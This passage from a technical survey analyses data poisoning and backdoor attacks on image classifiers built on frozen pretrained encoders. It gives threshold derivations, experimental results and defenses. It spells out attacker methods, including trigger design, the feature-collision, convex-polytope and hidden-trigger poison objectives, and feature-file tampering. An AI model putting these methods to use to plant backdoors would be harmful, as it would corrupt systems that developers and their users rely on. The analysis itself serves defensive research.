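The rates were also high on the GTSRB traffic signs, with an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 and 562 poisoned images, or 1.4% of the training set. Zhang and colleagues' three undefended results for that setting range from 91% to 96% for BadNets and from 83% to 92% for blended. When they replaced ResNet-18 with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, the rates were 87.57% for BadNets and 82.53% for blended.

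Clean-label poisoning also worked. SIG, an attack that adds a wave pattern to images of the target class and keeps their labels, reached 89.1% on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 altered images. A frozen encoder with 85% accuracy leaves many images hard to classify, so a pattern that appears only in the target class helps the head identify that class. The trigger does little in end-to-end training when the images are easily recognized without it.

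### Which difference could explain the gap

The number of poisoned images is not the explanation, because Zhang and colleagues used half as many and got a far stronger backdoor.

The head is an obvious suspect, since three layers can represent more than one. But this is only true if there are nonlinear steps between them. Without such steps, the layers collapse into one:

$$W_3\big(W_2(W_1 g + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3 = W g + b,$$

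where $W = W_3W_2W_1$ and $b$ collects the constants. *Secure Transfer Learning* is ambiguous on this point. Zhang and colleagues call the head "a simple MLP", and an MLP ordinarily has nonlinear steps. However, they also describe the output of its second-to-last layer as "merely a linear transformation" of the encoder's output, which would be false if there were any. They also set aside one group of defenses, which work by monitoring activation functions, on the grounds that training only the head does not affect those functions. Both remarks suggest a head with no nonlinear steps. If so, it could draw only the same boundaries as Huang and colleagues' single layer, although training might still settle on different weights.

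The trigger's size and strength could matter a great deal, because a larger patch or a stronger blend would probably shift the features more. Huang and colleagues' patch covered four of 1,024 pixels, and their blended picture was faint. Zhang and colleagues' appendix names the public toolbox that produced their triggers but gives no sizes or strengths.

The encoders also trained on different images, which may be the most important difference. About 5% of the images in Huang and colleagues' SimCLR training carried the trigger. A small patch often appears in only one of the two crops that SimCLR matches, so the training directly reduces the patch's effect on the features. Zhang and colleagues' encoder had no such training, because no STL-10 image contained the trigger.

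The same reasoning may explain why the blended attack did best against Huang and colleagues' head. The blended picture covers the whole image, so some of it appears in both crops. A batch of 512 images would contain about 26 with the trigger, so an encoder that detects it can rule out most of the other images when matching two crops. SimCLR's loss could then reward a feature for the blended trigger. Neither paper tests this explanation.

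Another possibility is that Huang and colleagues trained their head for too few epochs, ten, for it to learn the trigger. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss on clean and poisoned images during the first epochs. The head learned both at a similar pace under BadNets, but learned the clean images faster under the blended attack. If Huang and colleagues had stopped too early, the blended attack should have been weakened most, yet it had the highest success rate.

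No published experiment seems to vary only the head while keeping the encoder, trigger and poisoned labels the same. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) comes closest, comparing linear probing with zero-shot classification by class name on the same image-text encoders. Poisoning 0.01% of the encoder's training pairs produced a 50% attack success rate in the zero-shot classifiers, but a trigger that worked on a zero-shot classifier did not always work on the linear probe. Both classifiers are linear in the image features, so the same trigger-induced change in those features can be harmful or harmless depending on the head's weights. However, the experiment poisoned the encoder's training data rather than the labelled set.

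The missing experiment could use stored features from two encoders, one trained on the poisoned images and one not. A developer could then train dozens of heads in an afternoon, varying the number of layers, the trigger size and the number of epochs separately.

### When a linear head can use a trigger

A linear head applies the same weights to every image's trigger shift $\delta(x)$, so the trigger's average effect on the score depends only on the mean shift. The head can exploit a trigger that moves every image's features in roughly the same direction, but if the trigger moves different images in opposite directions, the same weights raise the score on some images and lower it on others.

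The shift also has to be large compared with the variation among clean images in that direction. Otherwise, a weight large enough to exploit the trigger would also change the scores of many clean images and raise the training loss.

As a small example of how these quantities combine, suppose there are two equally common classes, labeled $-1$ and $+1$, and the encoder outputs two features, $u$ and $v$. Feature $u$ separates the classes perfectly, while $v$ is independent of the class and has standard deviation $t$. The attacker picks examples from class $-1$ that make up a share $p$ of the whole training set, adds to each a trigger that raises $v$ by $a$, and changes their labels to $+1$.

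| Group | Share of the training set | $u$ | Mean of $v$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, class $-1$ | $\tfrac12 - p$ | $-1$ | 0 | $-1$ |
| Clean, class $+1$ | $\tfrac12$ | $+1$ | 0 | $+1$ |
| Poisoned | $p$ | $-1$ | $a$ | $+1$ |

The head computes the score $w_1u + w_2v + b$ and assigns class $+1$ when the score is positive. Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the average squared difference between score and label. From the table, $u$ has mean 0 and variance 1, $v$ has mean $pa$ and variance $t^2 + p(1-p)a^2$, and the label has mean $2p$. The best weights must satisfy

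$$w_1 - pa\,w_2 = 1-2p,$$

$$-pa\,w_1 + \big(t^2 + p(1-p)a^2\big)w_2 = pa(1-2p).$$

Substituting $w_1$ from the first equation into the second gives

$$w_2 = \frac{2p(1-2p)\,a}{t^2 + p(1-2p)\,a^2},$$

and the constant is $b = 2p - pa\,w_2$. The average triggered input has $u=-1$ and $v=a$, so its score is

$$-w_1 + a\,w_2 + b = -(1-4p) + (1-2p)\,a\,w_2.$$

Putting in the value of $w_2$ shows that this score is positive, and the head therefore wrong, when

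$$\frac{a}{t} > \sqrt{\frac{1-4p}{p(1-2p)}}.$$

The trigger has to shift $v$ by more than 9.9 standard deviations when 1% of the training set is poisoned, but 4.2 are enough when 5% is poisoned. For small $p$ the threshold is close to $1/\sqrt{p}$, so an attacker with a hundredth as many poisoned images needs a shift about ten times as large.

Testing on clean images would not reveal the attack. The average clean input from class $+1$ still gets a score of exactly 1. At the 1% threshold, the average clean input from class $-1$ gets about $-0.98$, and the variation in $v$ moves these scores by only about 0.1.

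The threshold marks the point where half of the triggered inputs are misclassified, if $v$ follows a normal distribution. The attack success rate at any other shift is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k^2 - K^2}{2k}\right), \qquad k = \frac{a}{t},$$

where $K$ is the threshold and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

| Trigger shift, in standard deviations | 1% poisoned | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
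|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 6 | 0% | 44% | 94% |
| 9 | 17% | 99% | 100% |
| 12 | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The attack's success rate rises steeply around the threshold. With 5% of the set poisoned, doubling the shift from three to six standard deviations raises the rate from 7% to 94%, which is about the difference between Huang and colleagues' results and Zhang and colleagues'. Two linear heads could therefore differ that much just because one trigger moved the features about twice as far. Real features would give a more gradual rise because the classes overlap, and a ten-class problem has different thresholds. Neither team measured the shift, so this explanation is a conjecture.

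### Features that clean images do not use

If $t = 0$, $v$ never varies among clean images and the threshold disappears. The formula gives $w_2 = 2/a$, and the average triggered input scores 1 for any positive $p$ and $a$. Changing the weight on $v$ doesn't affect the scores of clean images, so the head can use $v$ to detect the trigger without increasing its error on them.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for a wider class of models. The best direction for a trigger is the one in which clean data vary least. If clean data do not vary at all in that direction, an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed, provided the model is flexible enough.

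Regularization, which penalizes large weights during training, limits this. In the example, adding a penalty $\lambda w_2^2$ to the average squared error has the same effect as replacing $t^2$ with $t^2 + \lambda$. A direction with no natural variation then behaves as if it had a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and 1% of the set poisoned, the trigger must shift $v$ by at least 0.99, about half the distance between the two classes.

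*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, even with regularisation, a single poisoned example can backdoor a linear classifier if the example's shift along an unused direction exceeds $1/\sqrt{C}$, where a larger $C$ means weaker regularisation. This threshold is 0.1 at $C = 100$ and 1 at $C = 1$.

A frozen encoder can easily have feature directions that the training set doesn't use. With 500 labelled images and 1,024 features, the training images don't vary at all along more than half of the independent directions. A broad encoder used for a narrow task probably has many more directions along which they barely vary. For example, an encoder trained on web images may have features for text, logos and cartoons, which hardly vary among photographs of machine parts. A trigger that resembles a logo could shift those features. A broader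 encoder could therefore be less safe than a narrower one, even though it is more accurate.

Even with unused directions, a backdoor works only if the trigger shifts the features of training and test images in a similar way. The attacker edits pixels and does not choose this shift directly. A head with more features than training examples can also fit each poisoned image by its individual content, and that fit does not carry over to new images with the trigger.

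A stronger trigger is not always better for the attacker. In the example, $w_2$ is largest when $a/t = 1/\sqrt{p(1-2p)}$, or 4.7 at $p = 5\%$. Beyond that point, a smaller weight is enough to fit the poisoned images, so an attacker who trains with a very strong trigger and later uses a weaker one may fail. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) proves a related result, that the attack success rate for regularised linear models on data with many features peaks at a finite trigger strength. Experiments with ResNet-18 showed the same pattern. In the paper's analysis, clean accuracy also rises as the training trigger gets stronger, so a developer cannot count on a strong trigger to reduce it.

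### Frozen features need a larger trigger

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) proves a more general version of the worked example. The features of the two classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, so the classes can overlap. The attacker poisons a share $\pi$ of one class, which corresponds to $2p$ above. The model either is linear, which the paper compares to training a head on frozen features, or has an additional feature that adapts to the poisoned data.

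Let $S$ be half the distance between the class means, in standard deviations, so that the best clean accuracy is $\Phi(S)$. Let $A$ be the trigger shift in the same units, which is $a/t$ in the example. The theorem covers triggers that on their own carry no evidence for either class. For a linear model, as $\pi$ shrinks and $A$ grows with $e = \pi A^2$ held fixed, the attack success rate approaches

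$$\Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{e}{e+2}\right).$$

Setting this to 50% gives $e = 2S^2/(1+S^2)$. When the classes are far apart, $e$ is close to 2, so $A = \sqrt{2/\pi} = 1/\sqrt{p}$, the same threshold as in the example for small $p$. When the classes overlap so much that the best accuracy is 84%, $S = 1$ and $e = 1$, so the trigger shift can be about 30% smaller. Features that separate the classes well therefore make poisoning somewhat harder, as long as they do not also make the trigger easier to detect.

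The comparison with feature learning is the strongest theoretical argument for freezing. For a given attack success rate, trigger strength must grow as $\pi^{-1/2}$ in a linear model, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ in a model that adapts a feature. If the attacker has a hundredth as many poisoned examples, the trigger must be ten times as strong against the linear model, but only 3.2 times as strong against the model that adapts a feature. The adapted feature responds to the square of the trigger shift, so strong triggers have a disproportionate effect.

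Seddik and Seddik checked the theory with the means and variances of three image collections. For MNIST, the training examples were synthetic, drawn at random from a normal distribution fitted to the collection's handwritten digits. Poisoning 1% of one class with a trigger of strength 1 gave an attack success rate of 97% with feature learning and 15% without. In a separate test with neural networks, networks that adapted their features could be backdoored with a weaker trigger than networks that did not, at every poison rate tested.

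The paper is inconsistent about which triggers need the least strength. Its text describes them as those in directions where the data already vary a lot, but its formula and worked example show the opposite. The experiments used the direction of greatest variation, where an attacker needs the largest change, so a trigger in a direction with less variation would have needed less strength against both kinds of model.

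The theory also takes the trigger's effect on the features as given. With a real frozen encoder, that effect depends on what the encoder learned during pretraining, so it can't be derived from a formula about the head alone.

### Fixed patterns and distortions

The attack success rates Zhang and colleagues report vary greatly between triggers, even with the same encoder. The table gives the rates for heads trained on clean encoders with no further defense. ImageNet-10 is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and its encoder was trained on a larger ImageNet subset.

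| Attack | GTSRB | ImageNet-10 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.02% | 92.85% |
| Blended | 90.39% | 40.42% |
| SIG | 74.37% | 55.33% |
| Adap-Blend | 69.73% | 24.06% |
| Adap-Patch | 28.20% | 6.48% |
| WaNet | 8.81% | 3.33% |

The two Adap attacks modify the blended and patch attacks by varying the trigger between poisoned images to avoid detection. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of these attacks and WaNet to this variation, which fits the account of a linear head. Huang and colleagues' rate for WaNet was 9.48%, so the two teams agree on this attack but disagree sharply on BadNets and the blended attack.

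Cover images may also help explain WaNet's low rate. These images carry a form of the trigger but keep their correct labels, which weakens the association the head can learn between the trigger and the target label. Zhang and colleagues added them for WaNet and both Adap attacks. But they are unlikely to be the whole reason, because TaCT, an attack aimed at images of one chosen class, used the same proportion of cover images and still reached a rate of 89.20% on GTSRB and 95.00% on ImageNet-10.

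Blended and WaNet triggers already differ in the pixels. A blended trigger replaces an image $x$ with $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda q$, where $q$ is the attacker's picture and $\lambda$ is its strength. This changes the image by $\lambda(q-x)$. Averaged over many images, the change is a fixed, recognizable pattern, $\lambda(q-\bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the average image.

WaNet instead warps the image, computing each pixel from nearby ones. Its average change is the difference between the average image before and after warping. The average of thousands of photographs is a smooth blur, which warping hardly changes. The first layer of an image encoder is linear, so the average shift there is also close to zero. Later layers could still respond to the distortion itself. End-to-end training on poisoned labels encourages this response, but a clean encoder will have it only if its earlier training happened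 to produce it.

Measurements inside vision transformers support part of this account. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. For each layer, they subtracted the activations for a clean image from those for the same image with the trigger, then averaged the differences over many pairs to get the mean trigger shift.

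Across 33 models in which the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time, adding this one vector to the activations of clean images sent 93.7% of them to the target class. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct label for 53.8%. Karayalçin and colleagues then changed the weights so that the network could no longer produce activations along that direction. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. A single direction is therefore enough to carry most of these backdoors; only the blended attack on CIFAR-100 survived the change.

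Fixed triggers, such as BadNets and blended triggers, produced a usable direction from the earliest layers. For WaNet and other triggers that vary with the image, adding a single vector in those layers was less effective than the actual trigger. When Karayalçin and colleagues fine-tuned two other pretrained transformers, BadNets reached a high attack success rate in five epochs, but WaNet took 20. The pretrained features may already have contained most of what was needed to learn the BadNets trigger.

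These models were all trained on poisoned labels, which may have created the directions that carried the backdoor. In the standard vision transformer, the head takes as input the final vector at one position, the class token. The trigger usually reached the class token only in later layers, which the poisoned labels had also shaped. So the study can't show how far a trigger moves the final vector of a clean encoder. Zhang and colleagues' result of 87.57% for BadNets on a clean vision transformer suggests that at least one clean encoder kept enough information about the trigger for a head to use.

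### Where freezing protects and where it does not

The best evidence for protection comes from Huang and colleagues' setting, which combines a self-supervised encoder trained on the suspect images without their labels, a linear head, and a small or faint trigger. Attack success rates there are 5% to 12%, far below 100% but still too high for a system where one deliberate error can do serious harm. This result doesn't show that an encoder trained on other images would give the same protection, since training on the suspect images may be the reason the attacks mostly failed.

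Zhang and colleagues' results are the better guide for an encoder obtained elsewhere, and they show that freezing alone does not stop ordinary patch triggers. Their encoders were small, and neither team tested public encoders on the scale of DINOv3 or SigLIP 2. Such encoders separate classes better, which raises the threshold, but they may also respond more consistently to a sticker, a logo or a printed word. Until someone measures this, a developer should assume that a visible, fixed trigger can work.

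Freezing gives more reliable protection against triggers that distort each image differently, at least when the attacker has not designed the trigger for the encoder. Both teams found rates below 10% for WaNet. An attacker who knows the encoder can look for a pattern that produces a large, consistent shift in its features, and these results provide little evidence about how well freezing works then.

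A low poison rate also helps the defender, because the trigger must then shift the features further for a linear head to learn it. But Zhang and colleagues' attacks on traffic signs succeeded with only 1.4% of the training set poisoned, so a low rate gives little protection when the trigger stands out.

A linear head is safer than an MLP head, although the evidence for this is theoretical. Suppose a trigger raises one feature for half of the images and lowers it by the same amount for the other half. The mean shift is zero, so the feature doesn't help a linear head detect the trigger, but an MLP head can learn that both unusually high and unusually low values indicate the target class. Seddik and Seddik's adapted feature works in much the same way. In their theory, with 1% of the whole set poisoned and well-separated classes, such a feature lowers the 50% threshold from about 10 standard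 deviations to about 3.8. An MLP head that learned a similar feature from the frozen ones would lose much of the advantage of freezing the encoder.

The useful quantity for a particular encoder is the size of the mean trigger shift compared with the variation of clean features. A developer can estimate it from a few hundred trusted images by adding a candidate trigger, averaging the change $\bar\delta$ in the feature vectors and calculating

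$$\sqrt{\bar\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bar\delta},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the clean features within a class. In the worked example this is $a/t$. If there are more features than images, $\Sigma$ needs a small constant added to its diagonal before it can be inverted, in the same way that regularisation adds to $t^2$. A large value for a common sticker or logo means that the frozen features make the trigger easy for a linear head to learn. In that case the developer needs either a different encoder or a way of training the head that gives suspect examples less influence.

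## Poisons designed for an encoder the attacker knows

The design of standard triggers, such as a small patch or a faint picture, does not depend on the encoder. An attacker who has a copy of the encoder can compute any image's feature vector and adjust the pixels until the vector is where they want it. Anyone can download DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, so a developer who freezes one of them should assume that the attacker has the same encoder.

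### A trigger fitted to the wrong encoder

Huang and colleagues tested DBD against an attacker who prepares for it. They assumed that this attacker had the whole clean CIFAR-10 training set and knew the structure of the defender's network, and so could train a similar encoder. The attacker then adjusts the trigger's pixels to minimize

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \big\lVert g(T(x_i)) - \bar g\,\big\rVert \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \bar g - \bar g_k\big\rVert,$$

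where $g$ is the attacker's encoder, $x_1,\dots,x_M$ are the images to poison, $\bar g$ is the average feature vector of those images with the trigger, and $\bar g_k$ is the average for clean images of class $k$. The first term pulls the triggered images into one tight cluster, and the second pushes that cluster away from every class. A linear head could then detect the trigger without getting many clean images wrong. Huang and colleagues let the trigger cover all 32 × 32 pixels, however strange the result looked.

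The attack success rate was 99.70% against an undefended network and 1.02% against DBD. Huang and colleagues think this is most probably because DBD trains its own encoder from a new random initialization, so a trigger fitted to the attacker's weights has much less effect on the defender's encoder.

The experiment only weakly supports that explanation. The 99.70% isn't evidence that the optimization worked, because a plain 2 × 2 patch also reaches 100% on an undefended network. The 1.02% was measured after all three stages of DBD, including the filter and the final retraining, so the trigger may have survived in the frozen features and failed later. Testing a linear head on the attacker's own encoder would have shown whether the fitted trigger worked there.

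If the explanation is right, a public encoder removes the protection, because its weights are the same for everyone. The head still starts from random weights, but this makes little difference when the head is linear, because its cross-entropy loss is convex. The loss therefore has no separate local minima, and with regularization, training leads to the same weights from every starting point. The attacker is then uncertain only about the rest of the labelled data and details such as how the developer crops and resizes images.

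### Feature collision

Targeted poisoning gives the clearest demonstration of what a copy of the encoder is worth. Shafahi and colleagues used *feature collision* for their attack on the frozen InceptionV3 network, in which one poisoned image was enough in every trial. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label one particular picture of a fish, $x^*$, as a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary dog picture $x_0$ and looks for the image $x$ that minimizes

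$$\lVert g(x) - g(x^*)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - x_0\rVert^2.$$

The first term moves the image's feature vector toward the fish's. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog picture, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. A person who checks the result sees a dog and labels it "dog", but its feature vector lies among those of fish images.

For a linear head, it is easy to see when this works. Let $s(v) = u\cdot v + c$ be the dog score minus the fish score for feature vector $v$, and let $x_p$ be the finished poison. Then

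$$s\big(g(x^*)\big) = s\big(g(x_p)\big) + u\cdot\big(g(x^*) - g(x_p)\big).$$

The last term can't lower the score by more than $\lVert u\rVert$ times the distance between the two vectors. If the head classifies the poison as a dog by a larger margin than that, it must also classify the chosen fish as a dog. The attacker therefore needs a small distance in feature space and a head that fits the poisoned example. An attacker who has a copy of the encoder can check this distance before releasing the image.

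In Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, one poison rotated the head's decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. Most of the rotation happened in the first epoch, so stopping training early would probably not have prevented it. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%. An earlier method by Koh and Liang, which estimates how each training image influences a prediction, had succeeded in 57% of cases on the same task.

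Inspecting the images more closely would not have helped either. When Shafahi and colleagues limited the change in each pixel to 2 levels out of 255, the attack still succeeded every time. End-to-end training forced the attacker to leave more visible traces, since each of the 50 poisons needed there contained a copy of the chosen picture at 30% opacity.

The developer has more influence over whether the head fits the poison, but a modest increase in data did not stop the attack on InceptionV3. Shafahi and colleagues added 900 cat pictures, which brought the clean training set to 2,700 images, and one poison was still enough for each of the 100 pictures they tried. They point out that even then the head had more weights (6,144 across three classes) than training examples.

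When a head with 1,024 features is trained on 50,000 labelled images, misclassifying one poison among thousands of correctly labelled fish would raise the loss very little. The attack should therefore be most dangerous when the labelled set is small, which is also when developers have the most reason to freeze an encoder.

InceptionV3 is much older than the encoders developers would choose now, so the perfect success rate may not hold for newer ones. Collisions would be harder to produce against an encoder whose features follow an image's visible content more closely. The attacker can test whether they work on a given encoder using only its public weights.

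### Surrounding the chosen image

A collision computed on one encoder may not hold on another. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) looked for poisons that would work on an encoder the attacker had never seen. Their *convex polytope* attack tries to surround the chosen image with several poisons in feature space instead of matching it.

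Suppose the features have two dimensions and the chosen image is at $(0,0)$. Poisons at $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,1)$ are close to it, but a linear head with the score $v_2 - 0.5$ gives both poisons $0.5$ and the chosen image $-0.5$, so the attack fails. Poisons at $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$ are farther away, but the chosen image is halfway between them. Any linear score that is positive at both poisons must also be positive at the chosen image, because the score there is the average of their scores.

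The same argument covers any number of poisons. If the chosen image's vector is a weighted average of the poisons' vectors, with weights $c_j$ that are non-negative and add up to 1, then

$$s\big(g(x^*)\big) = \sum_j c_j\, s\big(g(x_j)\big),$$

which is positive whenever every term is. Every linear head that fits the poisons must therefore misclassify the chosen image. An MLP head can draw a curved boundary around it, so the guarantee doesn't apply there, although the attack may still work.

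To prepare for an unknown encoder, the attacker trains several substitutes $g_1,\dots,g_m$ on similar images and minimizes

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\lVert g_i(x^*) - \sum_j c_{ij}\, g_i(x_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert g_i(x^*)\rVert^2}$$

with a cap on how far any pixel may change. The weights $c_{ij}$ can differ from one encoder to the next, so the chosen image only has to be somewhere among the poisons, not at a fixed point. This looser requirement also makes the poisons less conspicuous. When Zhu and colleagues used pictures of hooks to attack a picture of a fish, plain feature collision on several encoders left a visible fish tail in one poison and almost a whole fish in another. The polytope poisons had no obvious pattern.

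Zhu and colleagues report success rates above 50% with 1% of the training set poisoned and no access to the victim's weights or outputs. They typically used about five poisons. If those five made up the 1%, the labelled set had only about 500 images, and a set that small again favours the attacker.

This result makes it risky to rely on a new random start, because the poisons often worked even though the victims' encoders had different weights from the substitutes. Huang and colleagues' 1.02% came from a fairly weak attack, which fitted the trigger to a single encoder. A more careful attacker would train several encoders and fit the trigger to all of them. It is uncertain whether that would break DBD, since a backdoor has to work on many images and DBD also filters the data.

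*Bullseye Polytope*, a 2021 successor by Aghakhani and colleagues, is designed to place the chosen image near the centre of the polytope. An image near the centre is more likely to stay inside if the victim's encoder arranges the features slightly differently.

### Backdoors with no trigger in the training images

Feature collision can also plant a backdoor. In a *hidden-trigger* attack, which Saha and colleagues introduced in 2020, the attacker picks an image $x'$ from some other class, adds the trigger to it, and makes a poison that matches the result in feature space:

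$$\lVert g(x) - g(T(x'))\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - x_0\rVert^2.$$

Here $x_0$ is an ordinary image of the target class. The poison looks like $x_0$, has the correct label and contains no visible trigger. The head learns to assign the target class to the region of feature space where triggered images lie. The attacker doesn't show the trigger until after deployment.

A developer who inspects every training image will therefore find no wrong labels or repeated patterns. But a poison's feature vector lies far from those of other images with the same label, and filters that compare nearest neighbours can use this distance to look for poisons.

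The attack still depends on the trigger shift. If the encoder gives $x'$ almost the same vector with and without the trigger, the poison is effectively a mislabelled image of the other class, and a head that learned it would also misclassify clean images of that class. However, an attacker who has the encoder can measure the shift for many candidate triggers and keep the one that moves the features furthest.

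### Lowering the overall accuracy

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, asked how much an attacker could damage a linear head on a trustworthy encoder without a trigger. They assumed the attacker knew the clean training data, the encoder's weights and the training procedure. Each poisoned image kept the label of the clean image it was made from.

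Their main method first finds head weights $\hat w$ that perform badly on test images. It then designs poisons that make those weights look like the end point of training:

$$\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\hat w) + \nabla L_{\text{poison}}(\hat w) = 0,$$

where $L$ is the total loss on each part of the data and $\nabla$ is its gradient with respect to the head's weights. Gradient descent stops where the combined gradient is zero. Because a linear head's loss is convex, any such point is also a lowest point of the loss, so ordinary training has no reason to move on to better weights.

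Lu and colleagues solved this in two ways. One was to adjust the images directly. The other, which they call *feature matching*, was to find harmful feature vectors first and then search for images that would produce them. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after the attacker added 1,500 poisoned examples to the 50,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The first encoder was a ResNet-18 pretrained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 itself, and the second was a larger ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Without the poisoned examples, accuracy was 89.71% with the first encoder and 93.03% with the second.

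| Attack | Encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 | Encoder pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images adjusted directly, no limits | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Images adjusted directly, kept close to real images | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| Harmful feature vectors added without any images | 36.61 | 43.02 |
| Feature matching, with a penalty on visible change | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Same, after removing images with abnormal pixel values | Not reported | 7.21 |

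The directly adjusted images that caused the large drops looked like noise, with pixel values about 100 times the normal size for the first encoder and 290 times for the second. Ordinary image files can't store such values, so this attack would fail against a developer who collects only normal ones. The 21.53-point drop also depended heavily on abnormal images, and it shrank by two-thirds when Lu and colleagues removed the 181 poisons outside the normal range, about an eighth of the total.

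They conclude that a head is easier to poison when the encoder was pretrained on a different dataset. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the second encoder also has four times as many features and receives larger images. The gap was also small after abnormal images were removed, when feature matching caused a drop of 7.21 points for the second encoder and 6.30 for the first.

The third row matters to anyone who stores features on disk. An attacker who could add 1,500 vectors to the file would cut the second classifier's accuracy from 93% to 50%. In the test on the first encoder, the added vectors were only slightly larger than normal ones, so a simple size check might miss them.

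The encoder gives real protection here, because it is hard to find plausible images that produce the feature vectors most harmful to overall accuracy. Shafahi and colleagues could match a feature vector with almost invisible changes to an image, which seems to contradict this. A likely reason for the difference is that they matched the vector of a real photograph, which the encoder can produce, while the most harmful vectors may not correspond to any natural image.

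Larger amounts of poison did more damage. When the attacker added one poisoned image for every clean one, feature matching with the same penalty lowered accuracy by 20.54 points on the first encoder. But an attacker who supplies half of the training set has easier options, such as relabelling images.

Lu and colleagues also tested *unlearnable examples*, in which the attacker adds a little noise to every training image so that a network learns the noise instead of the content. On CIFAR-10, the noise reduced the accuracy of a network trained from scratch from 94.77% to 19.93%. When the network started from the first encoder and all its weights were then trained, accuracy fell from 95.22% to 68.79%. With the encoder frozen, accuracy fell less, from 89.71% to 82.16%. Results with the second encoder were similar.

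A frozen encoder held up fairly well when the poisoned images could pass as real, and it did far better than training from scratch against unlearnable noise. In the rows without limits on the images, availability poisoning did serious damage, which is consistent with the reputation of linear classifiers for being easy to poison this way.

### A trigger that covers the object

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that several participants keep on their own machines. Each participant trains a copy and sends its updates to a server, which averages them. In *Let's Focus*, Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2024) attacked a version in which the server trains an encoder on public images and freezes it, and the participants train only an MLP head. A malicious participant can't change the encoder but has copies of it and the public images.

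The attack first finds the regions of an image that matter most for its classification, then fills them with a pattern that affects the model as real images of the target class would. Three of the ten participants were malicious. The table gives attack success rates in percent. CINIC-10 is a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
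|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed square | 17.6 | 11.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Fitted pattern in a corner | 32.3 | 22.3 | 7.8 | 18.9 |
| Same, with noise over the main features | 40.0 | 26.7 | 23.4 | 33.3 |
| Fitted pattern over the main features | 91.1 | 73.3 | 72.1 | 86.5 |

The full attack averaged 81%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. A version that penalized visible change still averaged 76%, but its triggers were still easier to detect than a small fixed square, according to a standard measure of visual similarity.

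It is unclear how much of this attack's success depends on a backdoor. The trigger replaces the most important part of the image with something the encoder represents as the target class, so even a head trained only on clean images might misclassify the result. Arazzi and colleagues don't report a success rate for such a head. Another of their results adds to the doubt. With one malicious participant among 100, the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time on every dataset, although that participant's updates had very little weight in the average. If the trigger works without poisoning, cleaning the training data won't stop it.

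Arazzi and colleagues attribute the failure of the fixed square to the frozen encoder, which they expect to discard features it did not learn in pretraining. That can't be a general rule, since Zhang and colleagues' patch triggers succeeded about 90% of the time on frozen encoders. One difference is that the server trained its encoder with class labels on half of the same dataset. Such training pushes the encoder to discard information unrelated to the classes, whereas a self-supervised encoder tends to keep more of the image. Honest participants also diluted the poison.

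Defenses that look for unusual updates mostly failed, and one of them, FoolsGold, increased the attack's success rate on all four datasets. Another defense was to pretrain the encoder with softened labels, which spread some of the probability over similar classes. This cut the success rate on SVHN from 72.1% to 32.2%, but only from 91.1% to 84.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.5% to 82.2% on GTSRB. Only someone who trains the encoder can use this defense, so it is unavailable to a developer who downloads one.

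### Making the attacker's copy less useful

Keeping the choice of encoder secret takes no extra work for the developer, but it is weak protection when only a few public encoders are popular. The polytope attack adds up the error over several encoders, so an attacker can include every likely candidate. Each additional encoder makes the poisons harder to optimize and slower to compute, so secrecy helps more when there are many plausible choices. Licence notices, published papers and job advertisements can all reveal the choice.

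Private weights protect better than a private choice among public weights. An attacker who can't download the encoder has to train substitutes on images similar to those the developer used. Everyday photographs are easy to get, but images similar to a hospital's own scans are much harder to find. Private weights may still not be enough, because Zhu and colleagues' poisons worked more than half the time without the victim's weights. Training a public encoder further on private images might also change its features too little to disrupt the feature match that the poisons rely on. The developer can roughly check this by crafting a few test poisons on the public version and measuring how well the match holds on the private one.

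Using several encoders forces the attacker to succeed on more than one, but the way the developer combines them matters. Joining their feature vectors into one long vector gives the head more features with which to fit a poisoned example. Training a separate head on each encoder and taking a majority vote avoids this, but may gain little. If a poison has a 50% chance of working on each of three encoders, independently, the chance that it works on at least two is

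$$3 \times 0.5^2 \times 0.5 + 0.5^3 = 0.5,$$

the same as for a single encoder. At 30% each, the vote lowers it to about 22%.

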